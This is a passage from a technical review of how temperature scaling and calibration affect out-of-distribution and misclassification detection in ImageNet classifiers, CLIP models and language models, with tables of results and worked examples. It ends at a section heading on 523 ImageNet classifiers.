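Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested a mild temperature on many more networks in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. The paper covers 525 classifiers and is the companion to their study of 523.

They took unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet. They removed any class that overlaps with a familiar one in meaning, such as "bear", because "brown bear" is an ImageNet class. For each network they then built tests at eleven levels of difficulty:

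1. Calculate the network's average confidence on 150 images of each unfamiliar class.
2. Sort the classes by this average. Classes with higher confidence are harder to detect.
3. Form groups of 1,000 neighboring classes, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
4. Measure AUROC on 50 other images of each class, with ImageNet's validation images as the familiar inputs.

At level 10, the networks did little better than guessing. Some classes are hard for nearly all of them. For example, every network classified more than half of the viceroy butterfly pictures as monarchs, a familiar species that looks almost the same.

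Galil and colleagues used ODIN with T = 2 and changed each pixel value by 0.00001. They chose both settings on seven of their 525 networks and applied them to all of them. The pixel change is less than a hundredth of the largest that suited DenseNet on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments, so the temperature probably produced most of the effect.

Detection improved for most networks but worsened for some, and the effect varied widely. For ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer that was the best detector in the study, AUROC rose by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. A mild temperature can therefore help detect new classes that closely resemble familiar ones, where ODIN's much higher temperature showed no benefit.

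The 9% gain may not be measured on the same images, because Galil and colleagues rebuilt the difficulty levels for each score, so the hardest classes for ODIN can differ from the hardest classes for the ordinary softmax. Zhang and colleagues object to the design for this reason. Galil and colleagues chose it because a fixed set of images can be biased against the network and score used to select them. For example, the earlier test set ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50's softmax score wrongly rated as in-distribution, and every other network in Galil and colleagues' study did better on it than ResNet-50.

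Replacing the softmax with the maximum logit gave more extreme results. It made detection worse for most networks but improved it by 10.6% for ViT-L/32-384, the best result for any combination of network and score. So a method that helps a few well-known networks may harm most of the others.

This study does not test calibration, because every network had the same temperature. If a network's calibrating temperature is 1.2, a gain at T = 2 suggests at most that calibration would give a smaller gain.

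### Networks with a calibrating temperature below 1

Calibrating an underconfident network means lowering T, which gives more weight to the runner-up. The lower T should make detection worse if familiar images have more uneven logits than unfamiliar ones, as in the ODIN experiments.

Suppose a network has ten classes. A dog picture has a gap of 4 to cat and 12 to each of the other eight classes, while an unfamiliar picture has a gap of 6 to each of the other nine.

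| | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the dog | 0.9987 | 0.982 | 0.866 |
| Confidence on the unfamiliar picture | 0.9996 | 0.978 | 0.691 |

The dog scores higher at T = 1 and at T = 2, but lower at T = 0.6. If 0.6 were the calibrating temperature, calibration would put this pair in the wrong order.

Neither OpenOOD nor the study of 525 networks reports separate results for networks with a calibrating temperature below 1, so the size of any loss is unknown. The prediction also depends on the pattern in the logits. Some of the 525 networks did worse at T = 2, which suggests that their familiar images do not have more uneven logits than unfamiliar ones. Lowering the temperature might help them. The question matters for newer networks such as ConvNeXt and EVA, which are often underconfident on ImageNet.

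### A very high temperature on ImageNet

In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) ran ODIN on ImageNet networks with T = 1,000. They left the images unchanged because changing them did not improve the results further, so their test isolated the effect of a very high temperature.

The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. The figures are averages over the four sets.

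| Network | FPR95, T = 1 | FPR95, T = 1,000 | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetv2-101 | 76.96% | 72.99% | 79.29% | 82.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.47% | 53.18% | 82.11% | 87.04% |

AUROC rose on all four sets for both networks, so the benefit of a very high temperature extends to networks with 1,000 classes, at least for images like these. OpenOOD places iNaturalist and Textures in its far group, and the scene collections are also unlike most ImageNet photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about near out-of-distribution images.

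### A detector that works best near T = 1

Huang and colleagues also introduced a detector called GradNorm, which worked best at a much lower temperature. It measures how strongly the weights in the network's last layer would be pushed by a training step towards equal probabilities for all classes. The push tends to be stronger for familiar images. Huang and colleagues show that the score is a product:

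score = (1/(KT)) × A × D

A = Σᵢ |aᵢ|

D = Σⱼ |1 − K pⱼ(T)|

Here aᵢ are the activations that enter the last layer, K is the number of classes, and pⱼ(T) is the probability of class j at temperature T. A measures the strength of the activations, and D measures how unequal the probabilities are. The table gives AUROC for ResNetv2-101 at some of the tested temperatures.

| T | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
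|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 74.46% | 78.80% | 72.84% | 72.84% | 74.74% |
| 0.5 | 80.01% | 81.47% | 76.38% | 75.29% | 78.29% |
| 1 | 90.33% | 89.03% | 84.82% | 81.07% | 86.31% |
| 2 | 87.33% | 91.67% | 87.54% | 77.98% | 86.13% |
| 4 | 79.68% | 89.87% | 85.97% | 70.96% | 81.62% |
| 32 | 74.18% | 86.49% | 82.33% | 65.71% | 77.18% |
| 1,024 | 73.73% | 86.09% | 81.90% | 65.27% | 76.75% |

The average is highest at T = 1, but only 0.18 points higher than at T = 2, and T = 2 is better for both sets of scenes.

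Temperature affects this score differently than it affects the maximum softmax probability. A doesn't depend on T, and the factor 1/(KT) is the same for every image, so T can change the ranking only through D.

At a very low T, nearly all the probability goes to one class. D is then close to 2(K−1) for every image, so the ranking depends on A alone. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 74.65% for A by itself, almost the same as the 74.74% at T = 0.0625.

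At a very high T, K pⱼ(T) is close to 1 + (zⱼ − z̄)/T, where z̄ is the mean logit. D is then close to

(1/T) × Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|

so the ranking approaches that of A multiplied by the total distance of the logits from their mean. This total counts every class, including those far below the mean, whereas the maximum softmax probability approaches a ranking by the mean gap.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to D shrinking towards zero, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to distinguish. But shrinking every score by the same factor would not affect AUROC. AUROC levels off near 77% instead of falling towards 50%, which is consistent with the ranking settling into a new, less useful order.

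On the network and four sets used to test GradNorm, the maximum softmax probability improved by 3.3 points at T = 1,000, so the GradNorm results are not evidence against high temperatures for that score. The best temperature depends on the score as well as on the network and the images.

### Why CLIP needs a softmax with a suitable temperature

CLIP and similar models classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, instead of using a trained logit for each class. An engineer writes the descriptions, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and the model turns them and the image into vectors. It then predicts the class whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's, as measured by cosine similarity.

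In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming and colleagues proposed a detection score called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). It is the maximum softmax probability with cosine similarities in place of logits:

MCM = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity to class i and τ is the temperature, which is 1 in most of the MCM experiments. CLIP's classification softmax also divides the similarities by a temperature, which is learned in training and which *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports as 0.01. Setting τ = 1 is therefore equivalent to T = 100 on CLIP's ordinary logits.

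The largest similarity alone is a poor score when there are many classes, because its values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Ming and colleagues found that the gap between the largest and average similarity is wider for familiar images. In a made-up example with 100 classes, a familiar image has a similarity of 0.27 to its own class, 0.26 to a similar class and 0.15 to each of the other 98. An unfamiliar image has a similarity of 0.28 to one class and 0.20 to each of the other 99.

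| Score | Familiar picture | Unfamiliar picture |
|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.968 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.01125 | 0.01082 |

Only τ = 1 ranks the familiar picture higher. The largest similarity doesn't take the other classes into account, and τ = 0.01 gives too much weight to the second most similar class.

At τ = 1 the softmax scores are very close together, although Ming and colleagues describe the softmax as magnifying the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. The benefit comes from comparing the largest similarity with the rest. The gaps between similarities are much smaller than 1, so the ranking is already close to a ranking by mean gap, which is why raising τ to 10 made little difference in Ming and colleagues' test.

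### What the theorem proves

Ming and colleagues' proof that the softmax accepts no more unfamiliar images than the largest similarity does requires the lower similarities of unfamiliar images to be fairly even. It also requires τ to be above

λ(K−1)(λ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1)

where λ is the threshold for the softmax score, λ₀ is the threshold for the largest similarity, s₂ is the second-largest similarity and δ is an upper limit on how far s₂ exceeds the lower similarities on average.

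Ming and colleagues estimated these values for a test that treats 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and iNaturalist as unfamiliar. With λ = 0.011, λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and s₂ = 0.23, the bound is about 0.65, so τ = 1 satisfies it. The result is sensitive to rounding. A threshold λ of 0.0105 would raise the bound to 1.25, and τ = 1 would no longer satisfy it.

The bound is also not a fixed minimum temperature for CLIP, because λ changes with τ. The theorem does not compare temperatures, so it cannot identify the best one.

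### Results for Maximum Concept Matching

The experiments support the softmax more strongly than the theorem does. These figures are for CLIP-B/16, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Familiar classes | AUROC, largest similarity | AUROC, MCM | FPR95, largest similarity | FPR95, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 83.59% | 90.77% | 69.08% | 42.74% |
| ImageNet-20 (20 classes) | 97.71% | 99.32% | 13.93% | 2.60% |
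| Food-101 | 99.28% | 99.43% | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| Stanford Cars | 99.98% | 99.89% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford Pets | 99.95% | 99.62% | 0.14% | 1.70% |

MCM helped most on ImageNet. On cars and pets, where the largest similarity was already almost perfect, MCM was slightly worse.

Whether a temperature of 1 is high or low depends on how much a model's logits differ. Ming and colleagues trained a classification layer on top of CLIP's image features, using ImageNet. Its maximum softmax probability at T = 1 had an average AUROC of 82.04%, while the energy score, which is calculated from the unnormalised logits and is usually close to the maximum logit, reached 92.26%. They conclude that the softmax harms detection in ordinary trained classifiers and helps it in models like CLIP. A simpler explanation for part of this difference is that a temperature of 1 is low for trained logits, which often differ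 by several units, and very high for CLIP's similarities, which differ by about 0.1.

Galil and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about CLIP. Their best CLIP model, when it scored each image by its largest similarity, detected unfamiliar classes better than 96% of the other models. Adding a softmax made this detection mediocre but made CLIP much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They prepared CLIP with its developers' code, so their softmax probably used τ = 0.01 instead of 1. If so, the two studies tested temperatures that differ by a factor of 100, and their results do not contradict each other.

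CLIP's advantage also shrank as the unfamiliar classes became harder, and at level 10 CLIP performed worse than the median model. Galil and colleagues suggest that similar names may be the cause, since the descriptions of a monarch butterfly and a viceroy butterfly, for example, share a word.

### Later work on vision-language models

Researchers still use MCM as a starting point. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines CLIP's predictions with those of classifiers trained on the familiar data, credits MCM with showing that temperature plays a key role in separating familiar from unfamiliar images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses MCM as its standard score for medical images and notes that the temperature depends on the dataset.

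*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025), however, found that temperature had little effect on the average result within a certain range. It tested temperatures from about 0.001 to 2 with several versions of CLIP. This finding may not apply to MCM, which compares each image only with descriptions of familiar classes, because the score used in these tests also includes descriptions of unfamiliar ones.

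The LogitGap method of Liang, Hou and colleagues needs no temperature because its score is the mean gap itself. Their theorem that LogitGap never does worse than MCM requires a temperature above 2(K−1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet, whereas the usual value is 1. The earlier counterexample to this theorem still works with gaps one-fifth as large, which fit within CLIP's similarity range of −1 to 1.

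### Learning a temperature during training

Recent work also uses temperature to train detectors. Outlier Exposure trains a network on its familiar classes and on a separate set of unfamiliar images, for which the target is an equal probability for every class. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this target discards useful information. A school bus is not a truck, but it looks more like a truck than a cat, and equal probabilities remove this difference.

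Wan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure, replaces the equal-probability target with the network's output at a temperature T between 1 and 10. This new target approaches equal probabilities as T grows. The method learns T during training, aiming to bring the target close to equal probabilities while keeping it close to the network's current output. Because the method uses T only during training, it changes the logits that the network learns, whereas ordinary temperature scaling leaves them fixed.

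They tested the method on OpenOOD v1.5 with ResNet-18 networks. The results below are for the version that learns T and the network's weights together.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, learned T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 94.82% | 95.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 96.00% | 97.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 88.30% | 88.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 81.41% | 86.04% |
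| ImageNet-200 | Near | 84.51% | 85.57% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 88.21% | 89.24% |

The largest gain was on CIFAR-100's far group, but a fixed temperature achieved much of it. The AUROC was 83.60% with T fixed at 3.5, 85.48% at 4.5 and 84.99% at 5.5. The last two had standard deviations of about 4 and 5 points between runs, so the advantage of learning T is uncertain on this group. The advantage is clearer on CIFAR-10, where the learned temperature beat all three fixed ones on both groups.

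A second version of the method alternates between updating T and updating the weights. T is updated only to make the target more even, which a higher T always does. The upper limit of 10 on T may therefore matter more than the learning.

Training on outliers does not always beat ordinary training. On ImageNet-200's far group, the outlier-trained network with the learned temperature had an AUROC of 89.24%, while a network trained without outliers had 90.13% at T = 1 and 90.82% after calibration. The outlier-trained network had a slightly better FPR95 than the ordinary network at T = 1, 33.08% against 35.43%.

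### How tuning on known unfamiliar data inflates results

A temperature chosen on the test images will look better than it would in use. In the GradNorm table, the average AUROC is 86.31% at T = 1. Choosing the best temperature for each set, T = 2 for the scene sets and T = 1 for the other two, would raise it to 87.65%. But an engineer who tuned T on SUN would choose T = 2 and get 77.98% on images like those in Textures, instead of 81.07% at T = 1.

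Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including ODIN's, for tuning settings on the same kinds of unfamiliar data they used for testing. In OpenOOD v1.5, they chose settings on separate unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR networks, these were 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 classes that do not appear in the test. With these settings, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10's near group was about 5 points lower than the ordinary softmax's, even though TinyImageNet also supplies part of that group.

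They also left out the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, on which ODIN had some of its best results. Resizing left visible artifacts in these images, so a detector can reject them based on the artifacts rather than their unfamiliar subjects.

Training outliers can still give a method an advantage when their classes are kept separate from those in the test sets. Outlier Exposure raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.27% to 88.30%, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its strength there to training outliers that resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On ImageNet-200's far-OOD group, it lowered AUROC from 90.13% to 89.02%.

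The calibrating temperature avoids this problem because engineers fit it without any unfamiliar data. Its gains on OpenOOD are small, but achieving them does not require knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

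## Why does calibration do so little for detecting misclassified inputs?

Calibration corrects how confident a network is, but misclassification detection depends on how the network's predictions rank by confidence. Temperature scaling can change this ranking only when there are more than two classes, and several experiments have found that the new ranking is no better at separating mistakes from correct answers.

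### Mistakes with one close rival

Many mistakes are probably confusions between two similar classes. When a network mistakes a dog for a fox, the logit for dog is often just below the logit for fox, and this small gap is the main sign that the answer may be wrong. A temperature above 1 makes confidence depend less on this gap and more on the gaps to the other classes. Confidence then falls less on such a mistake than on a prediction with no close second class.

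The next example uses made-up gaps for a network with ten classes.

| Prediction | Gaps | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one close rival | 1, and 10 for the other eight classes | 0.731 | 0.656 |
| Wrong, one close rival | 0.4, and 10 for the other eight classes | 0.599 | 0.563 |
| Right, no close rival | 3 for all nine classes | 0.691 | 0.451 |
| Wrong, no close rival | 3.4 for all nine classes | 0.769 | 0.517 |

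Raising T to 1.5 swaps the order of two of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The mistake with a close rival moves above the right answer without one, which makes detection worse, but the right answer with a close rival also moves above the mistake without one, which makes detection better. These changes cancel, so the AUROC stays at 1/2. Raising T does net harm only if close rivals are much more common among mistakes than among right answers.

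This explanation is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues, who ran the best-known test of temperature scaling on this task, do not measure how mistakes are distributed over the logit gaps. Cacioli's experiment with the softmax margin offers some indirect evidence. The AUROC was 0.841 at T = 1, where all the classes affect the ranking, and still 0.784 at T = 30, where the gap between the top class and the runner-up almost entirely decides it. The runner-up therefore seems to provide much of the information needed to detect mistakes, but not all of it. If T = 1 is already close to the best balance between the runner-up and the other classes, a moderate change in temperature in either direction will make little difference.

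### Fitting the temperature on the test images

Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a Wide ResNet, a DenseNet and the more recent ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For the CIFAR networks, they set aside 10% of the training images to fit T and repeated each experiment three times.

The researchers compared unscaled networks with two versions of temperature scaling. When they fitted the temperature T on validation images, as an engineer would, misclassification detection became slightly worse. To check whether a badly chosen T was the cause, they also fitted it on the test images, which is impossible in practice. The improvement over no scaling was "negligible".

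A larger or more representative validation set would therefore not have made the method work on these networks. However, a different temperature might have. Zhu and colleagues call the T from the test images optimal for failure prediction, but if they found it by minimising NLL, as in ordinary temperature scaling, another T could still have ranked the predictions better. Their result also covers only a few networks, and Galil and colleagues found gains on many others.

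### Calibration methods that change the training

The larger finding of Zhu and colleagues concerns methods that calibrate a network while it trains. They tested five:

- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion.
- Label smoothing sets the target for the true class slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other classes.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.
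- CS-KD encourages the network to give similar probabilities to different images of the same class.
- An L1 penalty discourages large logits.

The results for the 110-layer ResNet were as follows, with right answers as the positive cases for FPR95.

| Training method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76% | 45.01% | 85.00% |
| Mixup | 86.93% | 41.18% | 84.03% |
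| Label smoothing | 81.89% | 44.76% | 82.85% |
| Focal loss | 90.70% | 45.85% | 84.22% |
| CS-KD | 85.89% | 43.98% | 83.98% |
| L1 penalty | 87.19% | 45.71% | 82.73% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered AUROC by 3.83 points. Zhu and colleagues report that label smoothing lowered it by 9.07 points, although the averages in their results differ by 8.87. Focal loss had almost no effect on AUROC, even though it reduced the network's ECE from 4.14% to 1.60%.

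FPR95 did not get worse as AUROC did, and with mixup it improved slightly. FPR95 depends on how the least confident right answers compare with the mistakes, so the changes that lowered AUROC must be mostly higher up the confidence ranking. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that mixup and label smoothing lower confidence on right answers, including easy ones, which removes much of the difference in confidence between easy and hard images.

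These losses are not evidence against temperature scaling, because the training methods change the model's weights, logits and mistakes, and temperature scaling changes none of these. A summary such as "calibration harms failure prediction" lumps the large losses from some training methods together with the very small effect of T.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a tension between the two goals. Calibration requires a mix of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, whereas detection works best when right and wrong answers have different confidences. But a method can improve both. Theirs averages the weights from several points in training and trains the network to withstand small changes to them. The aim is to reach "flat" solutions, where such changes barely affect the loss. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the method raised AUROC from 90.76% to 93.76% and cut ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%.

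They also noticed that the ranking can deteriorate late in training, when the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising but its AUROC fell. Guo and colleagues had found that calibration also gets worse late in training. Temperature scaling can undo the general rise in confidence, but a single number fitted after training is unlikely to restore the ranking.

### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot explain the weak effect of calibration by asking why selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. For a network with accuracy a, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1 on accepted inputs at any coverage c up to a, and a/c at higher coverage. The selective-classification gap, Δ(c), is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. Its average over all coverage levels is the E-AURC.

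They derive an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_Bayes | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs, because their labels are ambiguous | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| ε_approx | How far the network falls short of that classifier on the accepted inputs | A more capable network |
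| ε_rank | The accuracy lost by accepting the wrong set of inputs | A score that orders inputs better |
| ε_stat | Random error from a limited number of examples | More examples |
| ε_misc | Imperfect training and changes in the data after training | Better optimisation, adaptation to the new data |

The ranking term has a simple formula. Let η(x) be the probability that the network's answer to input x is right. Then

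ε_rank(c) = (average η over the best set) − (average η over the accepted set)

where the best set is the fraction c of inputs with the highest η.

Suppose a network has a 95% chance of being right on each input in one half of the data and a 65% chance on each input in the other half, so its overall accuracy is 80%. It answers only the 50% of inputs on which it is most confident. A ranking that put every right answer ahead of every wrong one would give 100% accuracy on the answered inputs. Ranking by η, the true probability of being right, would select the easier half and give 95%. If 80% of the inputs the network answers come from the easier half and 20% from the harder half, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%, which is 11 percentage points below that of a perfect ranking. Ranking error accounts for 6 of those points, and the other 5 would remain even if the network ranked inputs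 by η.

This split into two parts is exact, whereas the sum of five terms is only an upper limit and can count the same error twice. In the example, ε_Bayes and ε_approx, read as Rabanser and Papernot describe them, add up to the whole error rate of 0.11 on the accepted inputs, and adding the ranking error brings the total to 0.17. An engineer can use the terms as a list of possible causes, but not as shares of the gap.

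### Why rescaling barely touches the ranking term

Temperature scaling changes neither the predictions nor η, so it can affect the gap only by changing which inputs the network accepts. As Rabanser and Papernot define it, ε_approx depends on the predicted labels and the accepted inputs. Monotone calibration changes neither, so their claim that it reduces ε_approx while leaving ε_rank unchanged can't be right.

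With more than two classes, temperature scaling can make inputs swap places in the confidence ranking, but most swaps don't change the accuracy of the accepted set at a given coverage. Only a swap that replaces an accepted input with a rejected one can do so. When T is close to 1, inputs that swap places must have had similar confidence before scaling. They will often have similar chances of being right, so replacing one with the other usually changes accuracy little. This last step is an inference, and it becomes weaker as T moves further from 1.

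### Four confidence scores on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score on CIFAR-100, with five runs of each. Two of them were the maximum softmax probability before and after temperature scaling. Another was self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training and adds an extra class for abstaining. The last was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, his doctoral thesis, gives these figures:

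| Network | Measure | Unscaled | Temperature-scaled | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| Small convolutional network | E-AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
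| WideResNet-50 | E-AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

The result is clearest for the small network, where temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but changed E-AURC by only 0.001. Self-adaptive training left most of the calibration error in place but improved the ranking more than scaling did.

The other two networks are a weaker test because scaling barely improved their calibration, and a temperature that does so little is also unlikely to change the ranking much. Scaling removed only 13% of the ResNet-18's calibration error and 24% of the WideResNet-50's, far less than in most of Guo and colleagues' experiments.

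The ensemble had the lowest E-AURC on all three networks. Unlike temperature scaling, an ensemble can correct mistakes, so some of this advantage may come from better accuracy, which also affects E-AURC.

### Can another network predict the mistakes?

Rabanser and Papernot also tested how much information about mistakes is missing from the confidence score. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small second network to predict, from the ResNet's internal features for each image, whether the ResNet's answer would be wrong. If the second network predicts mistakes more accurately than the ResNet's confidence does, the features contain information about mistakes that the confidence lacks.

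On CIFAR-10, the second network did little better than any of the four scores. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the unscaled and temperature-scaled confidence, but barely better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement.

Rabanser and Papernot measured this advantage by squared error, which reflects both calibration and ranking. But poor calibration is unlikely to explain all of it, because a large advantage remained after temperature scaling. The missing information seems to be in the network's features, and dividing the logits by a constant can't recover it.

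### Deferring pixels in retinal photographs

Maganti tested whether calibration helps to decide which pixels a doctor should check when a network marks the blood vessels in a retinal photograph. Maganti estimated the network's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and with test-time augmentation, which runs it on six flipped or rotated copies of the photograph. With both methods, pixels on which the runs disagree are the first candidates for checking.

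| Source of uncertainty | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC for mistakes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.19 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.722 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.35 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.881 |

Scaling left both AUROCs unchanged and made calibration slightly worse. The networks were already well calibrated, and Maganti fitted T on only four photographs. The training may also have caused an error that T can't correct. Maganti gave vessel pixels four times the usual weight in part of the loss, which would tend to raise the probability of "vessel" everywhere. Correcting that shift requires an offset, which temperature scaling lacks.

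The unchanged AUROC is expected, because Maganti ranked pixels by the disagreement between runs, which the reported scaling did not change. One of the deferral rules multiplies this disagreement by 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of "vessel", so that pixels with p near 0.5 rank higher. Scaling changes p and could therefore reorder pixels under this rule, but in practice it brought no improvement.

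The choice of uncertainty method and threshold mattered much more than calibration. With Monte Carlo dropout and one threshold for all photographs, deferring 33.4% of pixels cut the error rate on the remaining pixels by 26.5%. With test-time augmentation and a separate threshold for each photograph, deferring 25% cut the error rate by 79.5%.

### Language models

Studies of language models often report that temperature scaling greatly improves calibration but does not change the ranking. Many of these studies use questions with only two possible answers. If the confidence is a softmax over those two answers, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking.

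*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models as content moderators. The calibrating temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ranking of items by confidence, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate stayed the same. These temperatures are far from 1, so the ranking didn't stay the same merely because the adjustment was small. The ranking was still useful. When Gemma-2-9B handled only the half of the items on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of its most confident half wrong.

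In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Raising T lowered the ECE of the overconfident Gemma-31B and had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B. AUROC was "nearly unchanged" for both. With two options it should be exactly unchanged, so any difference must come from rounding or ties.

Some models state their confidence in words or numbers instead of providing logits. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats a stated confidence s as a two-class forecast with probabilities s and 1 − s, then applies temperature scaling to it. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the fitted temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62 but left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

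A stated confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, which no temperature can lower. The upper end of 0.62 therefore implies that the calculation first replaced 1 with a number about 10⁻¹⁰ below it. A different replacement would probably have led to a different T, so 47.9 doesn't only measure how overconfident the model was.

When a question has more than two answer options, temperature scaling can change how it ranks against other questions by confidence, so such questions can test whether scaling helps detect errors. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on two multiple-choice datasets, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Their confidence score was the maximum softmax probability for the first word or word fragment of the answer. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but did not reduce the selective-classification gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the model reduced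 both.

Model size and question difficulty also affected the gap. On MMLU, the E-AURC was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for a 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the noisiest labels.

Other studies with more than two options do not show how temperature scaling affects ranking. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a temperature on 1,000 four-choice questions and states that AUROC is invariant to it. That is guaranteed only with two options, and the study reports AUROC only at the fitted temperature. *XDecideBench* (2026) fits a temperature on English examples and applies it in twelve languages. On MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B ranged from 0.124 to 0.254 before scaling and from 0.027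 to 0.087 after. These figures measure only calibration, and the ranking could also have changed, since the task has many possible labels.

### Thresholds and costs

Calibrated probabilities can improve decisions even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose a two-class spam filter handles 1,000 messages and a temperature of 2 calibrates it perfectly. A human check costs 1 unit and a mistake costs 10. If the calibrated confidence is p, the expected cost of a mistake is 10 × (1 − p), so checking the message is worthwhile when p is below 0.90.

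| Messages | Original confidence | Calibrated confidence | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 12 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.813 | 56 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.634 | 110 |

If the company applies the 0.90 threshold to the original confidences, it checks only the last group. It pays 300 for the checks and about 680 for the 68 mistakes expected in the other two groups, for a total of about 980, barely less than the 1,000 it would cost to check everything. The original confidences also imply about 15 mistakes among the 700 unchecked messages, an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is almost 10%.

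With calibrated confidences, the same threshold sends the last two groups for checking. The checks cost 600 and the 12 remaining mistakes cost about 120, totalling 720. The expected error rate of 3% among the unchecked messages is correct. The order of the messages and the AUROC are the same in both cases.

With labelled examples, the company could have achieved the same saving without calibration. After finding too many mistakes in the 0.95 group, it would only need to raise the threshold on the original confidence to, say, 0.99. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses a labelled calibration set to choose thresholds that cap the error rate among accepted answers. With two options, a threshold chosen this way accepts the same answers whether or not the temperature is right.

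Calibration is more useful when the loss from a mistake differs from one input to the next. Each message then needs its own threshold. Suppose one message has an original confidence of 0.999 and a mistake on it would mean a loss of 100, while another has an original confidence of 0.95 and a mistake would mean a loss of 10. The original confidences give expected losses of 0.1 and 0.5, so a person with time to check only one message would choose the second. The calibrated confidences give expected losses of 3.1 and 1.9, so that person would choose the first.

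## When does temperature scaling improve misclassification detection?

Temperature scaling improves misclassification detection mainly when a network is underconfident, with a calibrating temperature below 1. A lower T makes the ranking depend more on the runner-up class, and for some ImageNet classifiers this has raised AUROC by about six points. Networks with a calibrating temperature above 1 usually lose a little AUROC. Much of the difference seems to come from training methods, which helps explain why studies of temperature scaling have reached opposite conclusions.

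### Results for 523 ImageNet classifiers

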